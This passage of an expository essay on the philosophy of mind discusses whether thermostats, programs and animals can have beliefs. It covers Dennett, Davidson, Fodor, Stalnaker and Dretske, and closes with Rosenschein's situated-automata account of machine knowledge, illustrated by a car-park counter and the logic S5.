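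In the clearest picture, about nine dots are wrong. Ten bits can give any dot's position, so a sender could describe the bars briefly and list the exceptions in about 90 bits. With 25% noise there are about 225 exceptions, and listing them this way would take 2,250 bits, more than sending the whole picture. But by Shannon's theory a more efficient code needs only about 730 bits on average, so the bars still pass the test. At 50% noise, the bars are gone and no code can be expected to save anything.

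Dennett's example of a belief-like pattern was a chess computer built inside Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells in which McCarthy had placed his robots. An observer could predict the computer's behavior perfectly by applying the rule for cells, but she would have to calculate a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. If she recognizes it as a chess player, she can predict its behavior with far less calculation by working out White's best move. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine.

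Dennett's view falls between two others. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern also exists, more cleanly, as sentences in an inner code in the brain. Dennett answered that a system can follow a good rule without representing it, as a bird's wing conforms to aerodynamic principles. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would stop talking about beliefs. Dennett thought that a more accurate description might be too cumbersome for anyone to want.

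The test allows more than one real pattern in the same data. Dennett imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who ascribe different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Each predicts her behavior well over the years and treats the failures as noise, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones has made one wrong prediction, just as Brown made others about whether she would order steak or lobster, and there may be no further fact that makes either interpretation the true one. Similarly, two people may agree on everything a device will do and still disagree about which program it is running, because they disagree about which of its outputs are errors.

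In *True Believers* Dennett had cited McCarthy's cryptogram argument with approval, and called radically different interpretations of a person "practically negligible". The example of Ella gives the possibility more weight, and makes McCarthy's hope for a single good interpretation look less secure. Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter test that might exclude some rival interpretations. He asked how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a pattern, as well as whether the pattern compresses the data, and argued that a short program can do the interpreting if the pattern is genuine. This test would rule out a belief predicate that could be written down only as an astronomically long table.

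### People who reason badly

The procedure begins by assuming perfect rationality, and people are not perfectly rational. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) argued that Dennett's version of belief leaves no way to describe ordinary mistakes. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change, she assumes that he is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is cheating her. Dennett had said that when a prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the other person knows or wants, and question his rationality only later. With mistakes like this one, Stich seems clearly right.

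Stich gives the example of Oscar, an engineer whose job was to stop dangerous operations at a factory, and who failed to stop one that caused an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognized as a warning, but nobody knew of the implication until a mathematician proved the necessary theorem six months later. This is a good defence of Oscar, but it depends on his not having believed something that followed from his other beliefs, and on the idealized account he would have believed it.

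One reply is to describe imperfect believers, with specified weaknesses in memory or reasoning, as variations on the ideal. Dennett was wary of this, and compared building a permitted level of error into the theory of belief to adding a chess rule that counts a game as legal if it has no more than some fixed number of illegal moves. But he later accepted that people correct their predictions using what they have learned about human failings, and insisted only that these corrections rest on a framework of rational norms.

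Dennett also argued that natural selection makes believers mostly rational. Stich pointed out that selection favors useful beliefs, which can be false. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids everything similar will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may live longer. In Stich's account, people judge others by comparison with themselves rather than with an ideal. They can easily describe mistakes they might make, but have trouble describing stranger ones. This account fits the lemonade stand well but is less helpful with programs, whose mistakes may be quite unlike ours.

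Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, was more sympathetic to Dennett but thought his method ascribes far too many beliefs. On that method, a mathematics student who knows the axioms of a theory would believe all its theorems, and any first-year logic student who wanted to give true answers should do very well in the exam. Jago called everything that follows from an agent's judgements its commitments, and placed its beliefs somewhere between the judgements it has actually made and these commitments. Dennett starts with all the commitments and removes some, but Jago could find no systematic way of doing so. One proposal Jago considered, from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, limits an agent's beliefs by how deeply a sentence nests phrases like "for every" and "there is". The agent would still believe every logical truth that contains no such phrases, however long, and the proposal assumes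 equal competence in every subject.

Jago therefore built beliefs up from below. The observer starts with a set B₀, containing what the agent's words and actions show it accepts and what it has directly experienced. She then lets the agent draw one inference at a time, using rules she thinks it follows, and stops after δ steps. If ◇φ means that one inference can lead to a set containing φ, then the agent believes φ when δ such steps can lead there:

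Bel φ = ◇^δ φ

She chooses the smallest δ that accounts for the behaviour. Suppose a scheduler's B₀ contains "the backup has run", "if the backup has run, it is in the log" and "if it is in the log, the operator can find it". Its only rule derives "q" from "p" and "if p then q". With δ = 1, the scheduler believes that the backup is in the log, but not that the operator can find it. With δ = 2, it can believe both.

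This gives a definite measure for McCarthy's requirement that a machine believe the "obvious" consequences of its beliefs. The cut-off is somewhat artificial, since an agent at the limit can believe p and "if p then q" without believing q. Jago compared it to drawing a line between red and orange, and recommended using a program's actual rules of inference where it has them. A program that stores no sentences has no such rules, so the observer would have to supply both the rules and the beliefs.

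### Whether a thermostat does enough to have beliefs

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wanted a condition that would rule out ascribing beliefs to thermostats. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he asked why anyone should explain behaviour by beliefs when a chemical or mechanical explanation goes deeper. He answered that beliefs can group episodes of behaviour that have nothing else in common. He considered talk of beliefs legitimate only when it does this, a requirement he called the unity condition.

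His example was a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One link between a stimulus and a movement covers all the cases, so there is no reason to mention what the creature thinks. Another animal might get food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. The situations in which it acts may have in common only that it could do something there to get food. An observer then needs the idea of getting food to describe the pattern, and this entitles her to include that idea in the animal's beliefs. To allow for error, Bennett also counted situations that merely resemble, to the animal's senses, ones in which food is available.

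A thermostat fails this test, because a single mechanism linking temperature to a switch explains everything it does. A chess program probably passes, since its moves in different positions may have little in common except that they help it win.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that what one theorist sees as a unifying concept, another will see as shorthand for a list of separate reflexes. He asked how flexible a system must be to count as a real believer, and held that systems only approximate an ideal, some better than others, as actual bearings approximate a frictionless one. Bennett agreed that it was a matter of degree, but thought that some things do not qualify at all. Dennett's reply has some force for programs, because any program's code is a complete account of how it responds to its inputs. Bennett's condition can distinguish between programs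 only if the length and variety of that account matter, which brings it close to Dennett's test of compression.

### Searle and borrowed meaning

John Searle objected to the whole approach in *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980). He held that causal features of the brain produce intentionality in people and animals, and that running a program is never enough by itself to produce it. He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that gives beliefs to both loses the distinction it was supposed to explain and leaves the word "belief" with little meaning. In a later book, in a passage reprinted by Futility Closet, he recalled that when he asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, McCarthy gave much the same three beliefs as in his paper.

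McCarthy replied to Searle that he did not think all machinery has beliefs. Light switches and calculators do not qualify, because ascribing beliefs to them is never the best way to express what someone knows about them, though it sometimes is for a thermostat. This answers the charge that the word "belief" would apply to everything, but not the charge that it means something different when applied to people.

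Those who side with Searle often distinguish original from derived intentionality. Marks on a map have derived intentionality because they are about a coastline only when people use them that way. On this view, a chess program's states are likewise about rooks only because its designers and users treat them that way, while a person's thoughts have original intentionality because they are about things regardless of how anyone else treats them.

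Dennett answered that human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection designed people much as engineers design machines. His example was a vending machine built to accept American quarters. If its owners move it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, that coin will put the machine in the same internal state as a quarter. Accepting the coin was an error in the United States but is correct in Panama, though nothing inside the machine has changed, because what counts as an error depends on the purposes of the machine's users. Dennett challenged his opponents to name a feature of a more sophisticated system, such as a brain, that would settle the question differently.

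Bennett accepted that an animal's beliefs depend on its relations to its surroundings, but denied that they depend on its origins. For centuries before anyone had heard of evolution, people ascribed beliefs to animals based on how the animals behaved in different circumstances. Dennett conceded that natural selection has no foresight and does not guarantee good designs, but added that some engineers are not very different, since they adopt whatever solution occurs to them. This comparison makes it more reasonable to call evolution a designer, but does not show that anyone needs to know about the designer to ascribe a belief. A machine's purpose does sometimes matter, as it did for McCarthy's thermostat with its wires cut.

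### Where McCarthy and Dennett differ

Dennett and McCarthy both defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats, but they used different criteria. Stich described an example of Dennett's in which two robots, Ruth and Sally, imitate a woman called Mary. Ruth runs the same program as Mary, while Sally runs a different one that produces the same actions. Dennett ascribed the same beliefs to all three, because the same ascriptions predict what they will do. McCarthy distrusted definitions based on behaviour alone, and his predicate B(s,p) applies to internal states. His method would require examining separately how Sally's states change, and it might not ascribe the same beliefs to her.

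McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), written before Dennett's paper appeared in print, suggests that Dennett's justification might be "overly pragmatist". McCarthy wanted more analysis of how systems represent beliefs physically, but added that most of it would be compatible with the ancient Greek idea that thinking takes place in the liver. He also suggested that the intentional stance might be one form of the design stance. Some systems could not achieve their goals with the information and computing power available to them unless they worked as the intentional stance describes, so describing their beliefs partly describes their design.

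He also thought that an observer can predict behavior during some malfunctions without falling back on physics. Someone who notices that an alarm clock is running slow can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. Likewise, people's failures often result from false beliefs, or from stubbornly pursuing a subgoal that conflicts with their main goal. Stich's examples of bad reasoning are less of a problem for an observer who can describe a faulty design this way.

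McCarthy's main complaint was that Dennett's criteria were too strict. He suspected that Dennett had made them strict to convince behaviourists, psychologists who avoided talk of beliefs. He again compared this to a number system that leaves out 0 and 1. He was not convinced that ascribing beliefs always requires ascribing goals, and guessed that "much more partial intentional structures are reasonable". For example, a device might record the temperature every hour but control nothing. McCarthy could say that it believes the room is at 70°F, whereas Dennett's procedure would also require ascribing a desire that the belief serves.

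## Whether belief requires language, and which sentence to ascribe

McCarthy was willing to ascribe a single belief to a device that records the temperature and controls nothing. Donald Davidson held that nothing can have just one belief and that only creatures with a language have beliefs. If he was right, thermostats and schedulers have no beliefs, even if it is useful to talk as if they did. His argument also raises a difficulty for people who disagree with him, because they need some reason to ascribe one sentence rather than another to a system that has no words of its own.

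### The dog at the wrong tree

Davidson took his main example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and disappears up a maple, but the dog doesn't see this, runs to the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost surely be right. Davidson mentioned a version of the story in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and examined it closely in *Rational Animals* (1982).

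Davidson noted that the oak happened to be the oldest tree nearby, and asked whether the dog also believed that the cat had climbed the oldest tree. For a person, this would be a separate belief, because she might not know that the oak was the oldest. Philosophers treat it as a mark of belief reports that replacing one description of a thing with another can turn a true report into a false one. Davidson found it hard to make sense of the question about the dog.

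One could reply that the dog believes, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson answered that the dog must still think of the tree in some way, and he doubted that the dog could think of it as a tree. That would require many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. None of these is essential by itself, but without many of them there would be no reason to call the dog's belief a belief about trees.

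Davidson's critics think he required too much of a believer. Dogs know things about trees that people ignore, such as their scents and their use in marking territory. And according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who knows no chemistry can apparently believe that boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about boron. Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), concluded that animals can have simple thoughts, although the words we use to report those thoughts have connections that go beyond anything the animals do. This is close to McCarthy's remark that the structure of an ascribed sentence belongs to our language. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), argued that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite content, this doesn't show that belief needs language unless nothing else has definite content. Davidson himself claimed only that the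 considerations he raised suggest there can't be much thought without language.

Davidson agreed that people successfully explain what dogs and frogs do by ascribing beliefs to them, and that there is no practical alternative. But he did not think this success showed that the animals have beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's movements by supposing that it wanted to destroy an airplane and believed that turning would achieve this. Davidson thought this observer might be justified but would be wrong, because the missile moves as it does only because its builders had that desire and those beliefs. This argument seems hasty. The builders wanted missiles to hit airplanes, but they had no belief about where this airplane would be at this moment. Only the missile's state carries that information. Davidson's other reason for denying that the missile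 has beliefs is better. The word "believes" suggests a rich range of further behaviour, and the missile has almost none.

### From belief to communication

Davidson's main argument does not depend on the dog's concept of a tree. Its steps are roughly these:

1. A creature with any propositional attitude, such as a hope or a desire, has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
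3. A creature with the concept of belief understands that what it believes may differ from what is true.
4. A creature can come to understand this only by communicating with others in a language.
5. Therefore only creatures with a language have propositional attitudes.

Davidson supported step 2 with an example about surprise. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties it and finds none. To be surprised, he has to notice that his earlier belief was false, not just replace it with a new one, and noticing this involves a belief about a belief. Davidson claimed that having any one belief requires a general stock of beliefs, and that no creature could have that stock without being able to be surprised in this way.

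Davidson offered an analogy for step 4. A person bolted to the ground could tell the direction of a distant object but not how far away it was. If he could move, he could take bearings from two places and work out the distance. Davidson thought that two creatures who respond to the same object and talk to each other about it similarly acquire the idea of how things are, independent of how either takes them to be. A university teaching note, *Donald Davidson*, illustrates this with two monkeys that scream whenever they see a lion. In poor light, one of them reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, which gives the other an example of a mistake. A lone monkey might make the same mistake but could never realize it. Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that communication is the only way to get the idea of objective truth.

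Malcolm's dog can show where the argument is most open to dispute. Suppose the dog hears the cat, looks round and corrects its course by running to the maple. An observer would naturally say that it has changed its mind. Davidson would answer that the dog has changed only its behaviour, and that a creature can discriminate, learn and generalize without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is so.

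Evidence about young children counts against this strict standard. Children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", but according to most developmental psychologists they do not understand that beliefs can be false until about four. Roskies argued that if having the concept of belief means understanding this, then children have beliefs before they have the concept, and step 2 is false. Other experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If so, the concept does not depend on language, and the later steps fail instead.

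Roskies thought Davidson probably had a weaker concept in mind, one that requires only a grasp of the difference between appearance and reality. She argued that infants have this too, because they can be surprised. In experiments by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched an experimenter put a toy behind a screen and then add another. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Davidson distinguished being surprised from being startled, and a program can compare a predicted reading with an actual one and log the mismatch without having any thought about its earlier beliefs. But the same distinction makes step 2 harder to defend, since Davidson would have to explain why detecting and correcting an error is not enough for belief. Glock found this part of the argument unconvincing, and *Some More Thoughts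 About Thought and Talk* (2002) questions the special importance Davidson gave to the concept of belief.

Davidson also considered an example that the philosopher Donald Weiss designed to show thought without communication. Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet, has never met another creature. He heats a piece of metal and tries to hammer it, but it will not bend. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson accepted that Arthur has beliefs if he is surprised, but complained that Weiss's description took the surprise for granted. Roskies raised a related problem for triangulation, which is that a creature has to see its partner as part of an external world before the partner can help it discover that there is one. She also saw no reason why joint action could not play the role that Davidson gave to speech.

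### Sentences that nobody speaks

Even if beliefs must have the structure of language, the language need not be one that anybody speaks. Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in an innate "language of thought". On this view, someone believes that P if she has an inner sentence that means P and can use it in reasoning and in working out how to get what she wants. Philosophers sometimes say that such a sentence is in her "belief box". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a spreadsheet. When a user types 4 into cell A1, the computer forms a sentence in its own code meaning "numerical value 4 in cell A1". If column B has to be twice column A, the computer then forms another sentence, meaning "numerical value 8 in cell B1". The advice taker would be a good model of a believer in this sense, and a dog could be a believer without speaking.

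Fodor also rejected Davidson's claim that each belief depends on many others. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, described Fodor as holding that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its causal link to something in the world. Fodor accepted that a creature's entire mental life could therefore consist of the thought that three is a prime number. His view would also allow a device to have just one belief, but only if the device contained the right kind of symbol.

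His main reason for believing in inner sentences was that thoughts seem to have reusable parts. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. If thoughts were separate states with no parts in common, this would be a coincidence. The thermostat's states have no common parts, and it cannot rearrange "The room is too cold" to form another belief. But maps have reusable parts too. A map that can show the river north of the mountain can also show the mountain north of the river. Maps are also easier to update than a list of sentences, because moving the mountain changes its distance from everything else at once, while the list would need many separate corrections. Maps are worse at representing inconsistent beliefs, or vague ones such as "there are some lakes east of the mountain".

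Dennett thought that some version of Fodor's hypothesis would probably prove correct, because a finite brain copes with an almost unlimited range of situations and language is the only known system of representation that could explain how. But he denied that this was obvious. He argued that speaking a language makes our attitudes look more like sentences than they are. A customer who asks for baked beans would be surprised if the waiter asked how many, because he doesn't want any particular number.

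The chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early" is a harder case for Fodor's view. The program stores many specific strategies, and the habit comes from their combined effect. Defenders of inner sentences already accept that a person can believe something without storing it. For example, someone who has stored "There are 8 planets" also believes that there are fewer than 9, fewer than 10 and so on. These defenders call such beliefs implicit, and often require that the believer could quickly derive them from a stored one. The belief about the queen does not meet this requirement, because the program stores nothing from which it could be quickly derived.

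They can then deny that the program has the belief, as Cummins did, or allow implicit beliefs that emerge from a system's structure. If they allow a belief wherever the behaviour fits, the inner sentences no longer matter. Denying the belief loses little here, since "it brings its queen out early" predicts the same moves. The word "thinks" would add information if the program found other ways to bring out its queen when an opponent blocked the usual one.

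### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Dispositionalists accept that inner sentences do not matter to whether someone has a belief. In the traditional version of their view, believing P means being disposed to act as though P is true. This includes agreeing when someone says it, relying on it in planning, and showing surprise if it turns out false. If an alien called Rudolfo arrived and became a tax lawyer and football fan, it would seem natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knew what was in his head.

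The standard objection to defining beliefs as dispositions to act is that no belief has its own characteristic behaviour. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will help. Another objection is that people can hide their beliefs, as someone in Moscow in 1937 might have hidden the belief that Stalin's purges were wrong. Eric Schwitzgebel and other recent dispositionalists therefore include dispositions to feel and think as well as to act, and freely mention other beliefs and desires when describing these dispositions. In a passage quoted on Stephen Downes's website, Schwitzgebel argues that the rival view, which requires stored representations, "overcommits on cognitive architecture".

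Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum replied that representations explain psychological findings that dispositions do not. Schwitzgebel had also claimed that his view better handles "in-between" cases, in which a person partly fits the pattern for a belief. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argued that his changes to the older view fail.

Programs make this dispute easier to follow, because an engineer can look for the stored sentence. If there isn't one, a dispositional account still lets us ascribe a belief. But a scheduler presumably has no private feelings, so Schwitzgebel's broader list adds little beyond the way one internal state leads to another. For programs, his account is therefore close to McCarthy's B(s,p).

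### Which sentence a thermostat believes

An observer who decides to ascribe a belief still has to choose the sentence p. Dennett first granted a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, but then admitted that this was too generous because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. All it can believe is that something is too F or too G, and that if it wants that thing to be more F, it should do K. The same mechanism, connected to a float and a pump, would control the water in a tank. The four states of McCarthy's thermostat would work just as before, but the observer would now ascribe the belief "The water is too low" to state A.

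Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. Its designers give it an eye that can recognize people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. They add some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. They also have it choose the boiler's fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything else, such as heating a tank of water. Eventually it becomes practically impossible to find another setting in which the device would work, and the observer can say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room.

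As Dennett adds parts to his thermostat, it gradually acquires the network of connections that Davidson required. One addition, an ear, lets it use language, but most of the others do not. Dennett saw no point in this process at which real representation begins. The thermostat's belief is about this boiler rather than another simply because it controls this one. An observer can therefore test any proposed sentence by asking what else the system could be controlling with the same states and transitions.

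### Belief as a set of possible situations

Robert Stalnaker's account partly removes the need to choose a sentence. In his view, the content of a belief is the set of possible situations ("possible worlds") in which it is true. To ascribe a belief is to specify which possibilities the believer rules out. With the dial at 70°F, "The room is too cold" and "The room is at least a degree below the setting" rule out the same situations, so it does not matter which sentence an observer uses for state A.

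This approach suits systems whose beliefs are rough. Stalnaker discussed a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" before she understands what doctors are. At first she can rule out only some situations in which her father is not a doctor, and she rules out more as she learns. There is no need to find the exact moment she starts to believe the sentence.

It also suggests an answer to Davidson's question about the oldest tree. If the dog would still have run to the oak had an older tree been standing beside it, its belief leaves open whether the oak is the oldest. The observer then has a reason to leave "oldest" out of the sentence, even though the dog has said nothing.

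But some differences between beliefs disappear. Suppose a kitchen robot has counted the biscuits in a jar. One observer says it believes that there are seven biscuits, and another that the number of biscuits is a number whose square is 49. If n(w) is the number of biscuits in situation w, the two contents are the same set, because a jar cannot hold fewer than zero biscuits:

{w : n(w) = 7} = {w : n(w)² = 49}

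A child who can count but has never heard of squares seems to believe only that there are seven biscuits. The difference matters for a robot if it has to put out one plate per biscuit, because a robot that stored only the square of the number would have to calculate the root first.

The problem is worse for pure mathematics. "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are both true in every possible situation, so anyone who believed one would believe the other. Stalnaker replied that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, such as the belief that the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth. Few philosophers have accepted this reply, and it is of little use for a program that has no sentences to have beliefs about.

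### How a state can be wrong

A state can be a false belief only if it can mean P when P is false. This is hard to explain if a state means whatever causes it. For example, a scheduler might set a job's "done" bit when the job starts, even if the job then crashes. If the bit meant whatever causes it to be set, it would mean only that the job has started, and it would never be wrong.

Fodor tried to explain error in purely causal terms. Suppose an animal has an inner symbol for dogs, and a fox at dusk sometimes triggers it. Foxes trigger it only because dogs do, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes did not. Fodor therefore held that the symbol means "dog" and that the animal is mistaken when a fox triggers it. Dennett doubted that this account avoided appealing to purposes, because Fodor's full definition also required the animal to be in the best conditions for perceiving. The account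 also does not clearly help with the scheduler, whose bit responds to the start of a job whether or not the job later crashes.

Fred Dretske instead explained representation in terms of function. In his account, a system represents P if one of its parts is in a state that the part has the function of entering only when P holds. If the part enters that state when P doesn't hold, the system misrepresents. The scheduler's bit has the function of marking jobs that have run, so after a crash it misrepresents whether the job has run.

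Dretske's best-known example concerns marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere magnetic north points partly downward, so by following their magnets the bacteria swim away from oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to them. If someone moved them to the southern hemisphere, the magnets would lead them up towards the oxygen. This would be an error if the sentence we ascribe to them is "safe water is that way", but not if it is "magnetic north is that way". Dretske did not think the bacteria had beliefs under either sentence. He thought belief required a whole set of such indicators, working together to guide behaviour and acquired partly through learning, though he regarded how many were needed as largely a matter of terminology. An ordinary thermostat would not qualify either, because it learns nothing.

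Ruth Millikan answers the question about the bacteria by looking at how they use the magnet. Following it helped their ancestors survive when it led to water with little oxygen, so the magnet represents where that water is, and in the south it is wrong. In her account, what a state is for depends on the history of selection or learning that produced it. Two systems could therefore have states with the same causes and effects but different contents, for example if one team built a device to control a room and another happened to build an identical device to control a tank. An observer with only the state tables could not tell which device was which.

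## Knowledge as the information a state carries

The computer scientist Stanley Rosenschein proposed the situated-automata approach, which analyzes knowledge as a relation between a machine's state and the state of its environment over time. Working out what the machine knows therefore involves studying its surroundings as well as its states. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts this approach with the usual view in AI, which was that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact or can derive one from sentences it stores.

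Call a complete description of the machine and its surroundings at one moment a situation, and let M(s) be the set of all possible situations in which the machine is in state s. Then:

K(s,p) if and only if p is true in every situation in M(s)

K(s,p) means that the machine knows p in state s. No part of the machine has to express p. By this definition, when Cummins's fault-finding program starts testing the capacitors, it knows that the power supply has passed its test.

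K is the kind of general first-order predicate that McCarthy thought impossible for belief. It can apply to every machine because M(s) depends on the whole program and its surroundings, so the same bit value can carry different information in two programs. But K describes only knowledge, which, unlike belief, can't be false.

Engineers were already using the word in roughly this way. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) give a typical remark about computer networks: once the sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows the packet has arrived and can safely discard its copy. In the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), Fagin, Halpern and colleagues find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires.

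### A counter that knows there are three cars

Suppose a car park has six spaces and a two-bit counter that adds one when a car enters and subtracts one when a car leaves. Two bits have only four values, so the counter goes back to 0 if a car enters in state 3, and goes to 3 if a car leaves in state 0. The counter starts at 0 with the car park empty. The sensors never miss a car, cars pass one at a time, and none can enter when the car park is full.

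| State | Possible numbers of cars | After an arrival | After a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 4 | state 1: 1 or 5 | state 3: 3 |
| 1 | 1 or 5 | state 2: 2 or 6 | state 0: 0 or 4 |
| 2 | 2 or 6 | state 3: 3 | state 1: 1 or 5 |
| 3 | 3 | state 0: 0 or 4 | state 2: 2 or 6 |

In state 3 the machine knows that there are three cars, because the next number consistent with that state is seven and the car park has no room for seven. In state 2 it knows only that there are two or six, and therefore that the number is even and the car park is not empty.

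Some events add knowledge. In state 0, the car park holds either no cars or four. If a car then leaves, the car park can't have been empty, so there were four cars and there are now three. If a car arrives in state 2, the car park can't have been full, so there were two cars and there are now three.

Other events destroy knowledge. A person who knew there were three cars and saw another arrive would know there were four, but the counter goes to state 0. That is also its state after the last car leaves, so it no longer knows whether there are four cars or none.

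Researchers who verify programs often avoid this kind of forgetting by defining knowledge differently. In *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2025), what a program thread knows at a given moment depends on its whole history of observations. A counter that kept its whole history would always know the number of cars, because it started with an empty car park. A third bit would also be enough, although the counter still wouldn't know how many cars had been there an hour earlier.

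### Why this knowledge follows the logic S5

Modal logics add operators such as "it is necessary that" or "the machine knows that" to ordinary logic. Rosenschein and Leslie Pack Kaelbling pointed out in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1986) that knowledge defined by correlation satisfies the modal logic S5, even though the machine stores no formulas. The machine's states sort all possible situations into groups that do not overlap. In the car park, the groups are the situations with 0 or 4 cars, 1 or 5, 2 or 6, and 3. If Kp means that the machine knows p in its present state, each principle of S5 follows from this grouping.

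| Principle | In words | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Kp ∧ K(p → q) → Kq | The machine knows whatever follows from what it knows | If p and "if p then q" are true throughout the group, so is q |
| Kp → p | It knows only truths | The actual situation belongs to the group |
| Kp → KKp | If it knows something, it knows that it knows it | The machine is in the same state throughout the group, so it knows p throughout |
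| ¬Kp → K¬Kp | If it does not know something, it knows that it does not | For the same reason, it fails to know p throughout |
| If p is a logical truth, then Kp | It knows every logical truth | Logical truths are true in every situation |

The fourth principle is the most disputed as a claim about people. According to the lecture notes *Epistemic Logic*, Hintikka found it implausible in 1962, although he accepted the second and third. Someone who is confident of something false does not know it, but she is unaware that she does not know it. The principle raises no such problem for the counter. In state 2, the counter does not know that there are two cars, whether there are two or six. It therefore "knows" that it does not know, without having any thought about itself.

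### From a specification to a circuit

The same definition can be used to design machines. The designer decides what each state should mean, and the transitions follow. In a 1989 paper reprinted in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990), Rosenschein gave a rule for the next state after input u in state s, which can be written as:

f(u,s) = R(Next(M_in(u) ∩ M(s)))

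Here M_in(u) is the set of situations in which input u occurs. The designer takes the situations that fit both the input and the present state, works out which situations could follow them (Next), and chooses the state with the most specific meaning that still covers all of these (R).

Suppose a car arrives in state 2. The state allows two or six cars, but the arrival excludes six, so there are now three cars and R chooses state 3. If a car arrives in state 3, there must be four cars. No state means exactly four, so R has to choose state 0, which means "none or four", and the knowledge that there are exactly four is lost.

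Rosenschein proved by induction that a machine built this way is always in a state whose meaning is true. The initial state's meaning is true at the start. If the meanings of the current state and input are true now, then Next gives a proposition that is true at the following moment, and R always gives a new state whose meaning follows from that proposition.

Rosenschein wrote a compiler called RULER that does this from logical descriptions. A 1994 survey page, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, quotes Kaelbling's example of a machine that tracks whether the ground is wet. The designer tells RULER that it is raining whenever input bit 1 is on, that the ground is wet whenever it rains, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The designer also asks for an output bit that is on only when the ground is wet.

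To see what such a circuit might look like, suppose that another input, bit 2, is on only when the sun is not out, and that ground which is wet now will still be wet a moment later if the sun is not out. There are then two ways to prove that the ground will be wet at the next moment. Either it is raining now, or the output bit is already on, and in both cases bit 2 must be on. The circuit is therefore:

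next output = bit 2 AND (bit 1 OR present output)

The circuit uses two gates and one bit of memory. It contains no symbol for rain or ground, and it makes no deductions because the compiler has already made them. When the output is off, the ground may be wet or dry.

Infinitely many sentences may follow from the information in one bit, but the machine doesn't have to store or derive any of them, so it can update its state in a fixed time. The compiler does the deduction instead, and no general method can always complete it if the language is unrestricted. RULER therefore accepts only a limited kind of rule. If someone stops RULER early, the circuit it produces is still correct but may carry less information. Rosenschein and Kaelbling report success on several small examples of tracking objects, which is evidence that the method works, but not that it works for large programs.

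A compiler can greatly simplify a condition about knowledge. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) gives an example in which several agents, some of which may fail, must decide on a common value, 0 or 1. An agent may decide on a value once it knows that a certain fact about the agents' starting values is common knowledge among those still working. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A tool called MCK calculated that the agents have no such knowledge at time 1, and that at time 2 an agent can test for it by checking one entry in a local variable, `values_received`.

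### When S5 leaves something out

S5 describes what every machine's knowledge has in common, but the way a particular system works may rule out combinations of knowledge that S5 allows. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) gives an example with two robots, Alice and Bob, who observe the weather and then send each other honest messages. This system rules out a state, allowed by S5, in which Alice does not know whether it is raining in San Francisco but does know that either it is raining and Bob knows this, or it is not raining and Bob does not know that it isn't.

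This description is consistent with S5, but suppose it is not raining. Bob could then tell Alice that he does not know that it is raining, and she would conclude that it is dry. The robots would have discovered this just by talking, although neither had any evidence of it, which is impossible. So it must be raining. The same reasoning applies in every situation compatible with Alice's state, so she already knows that it is raining, which contradicts the description.

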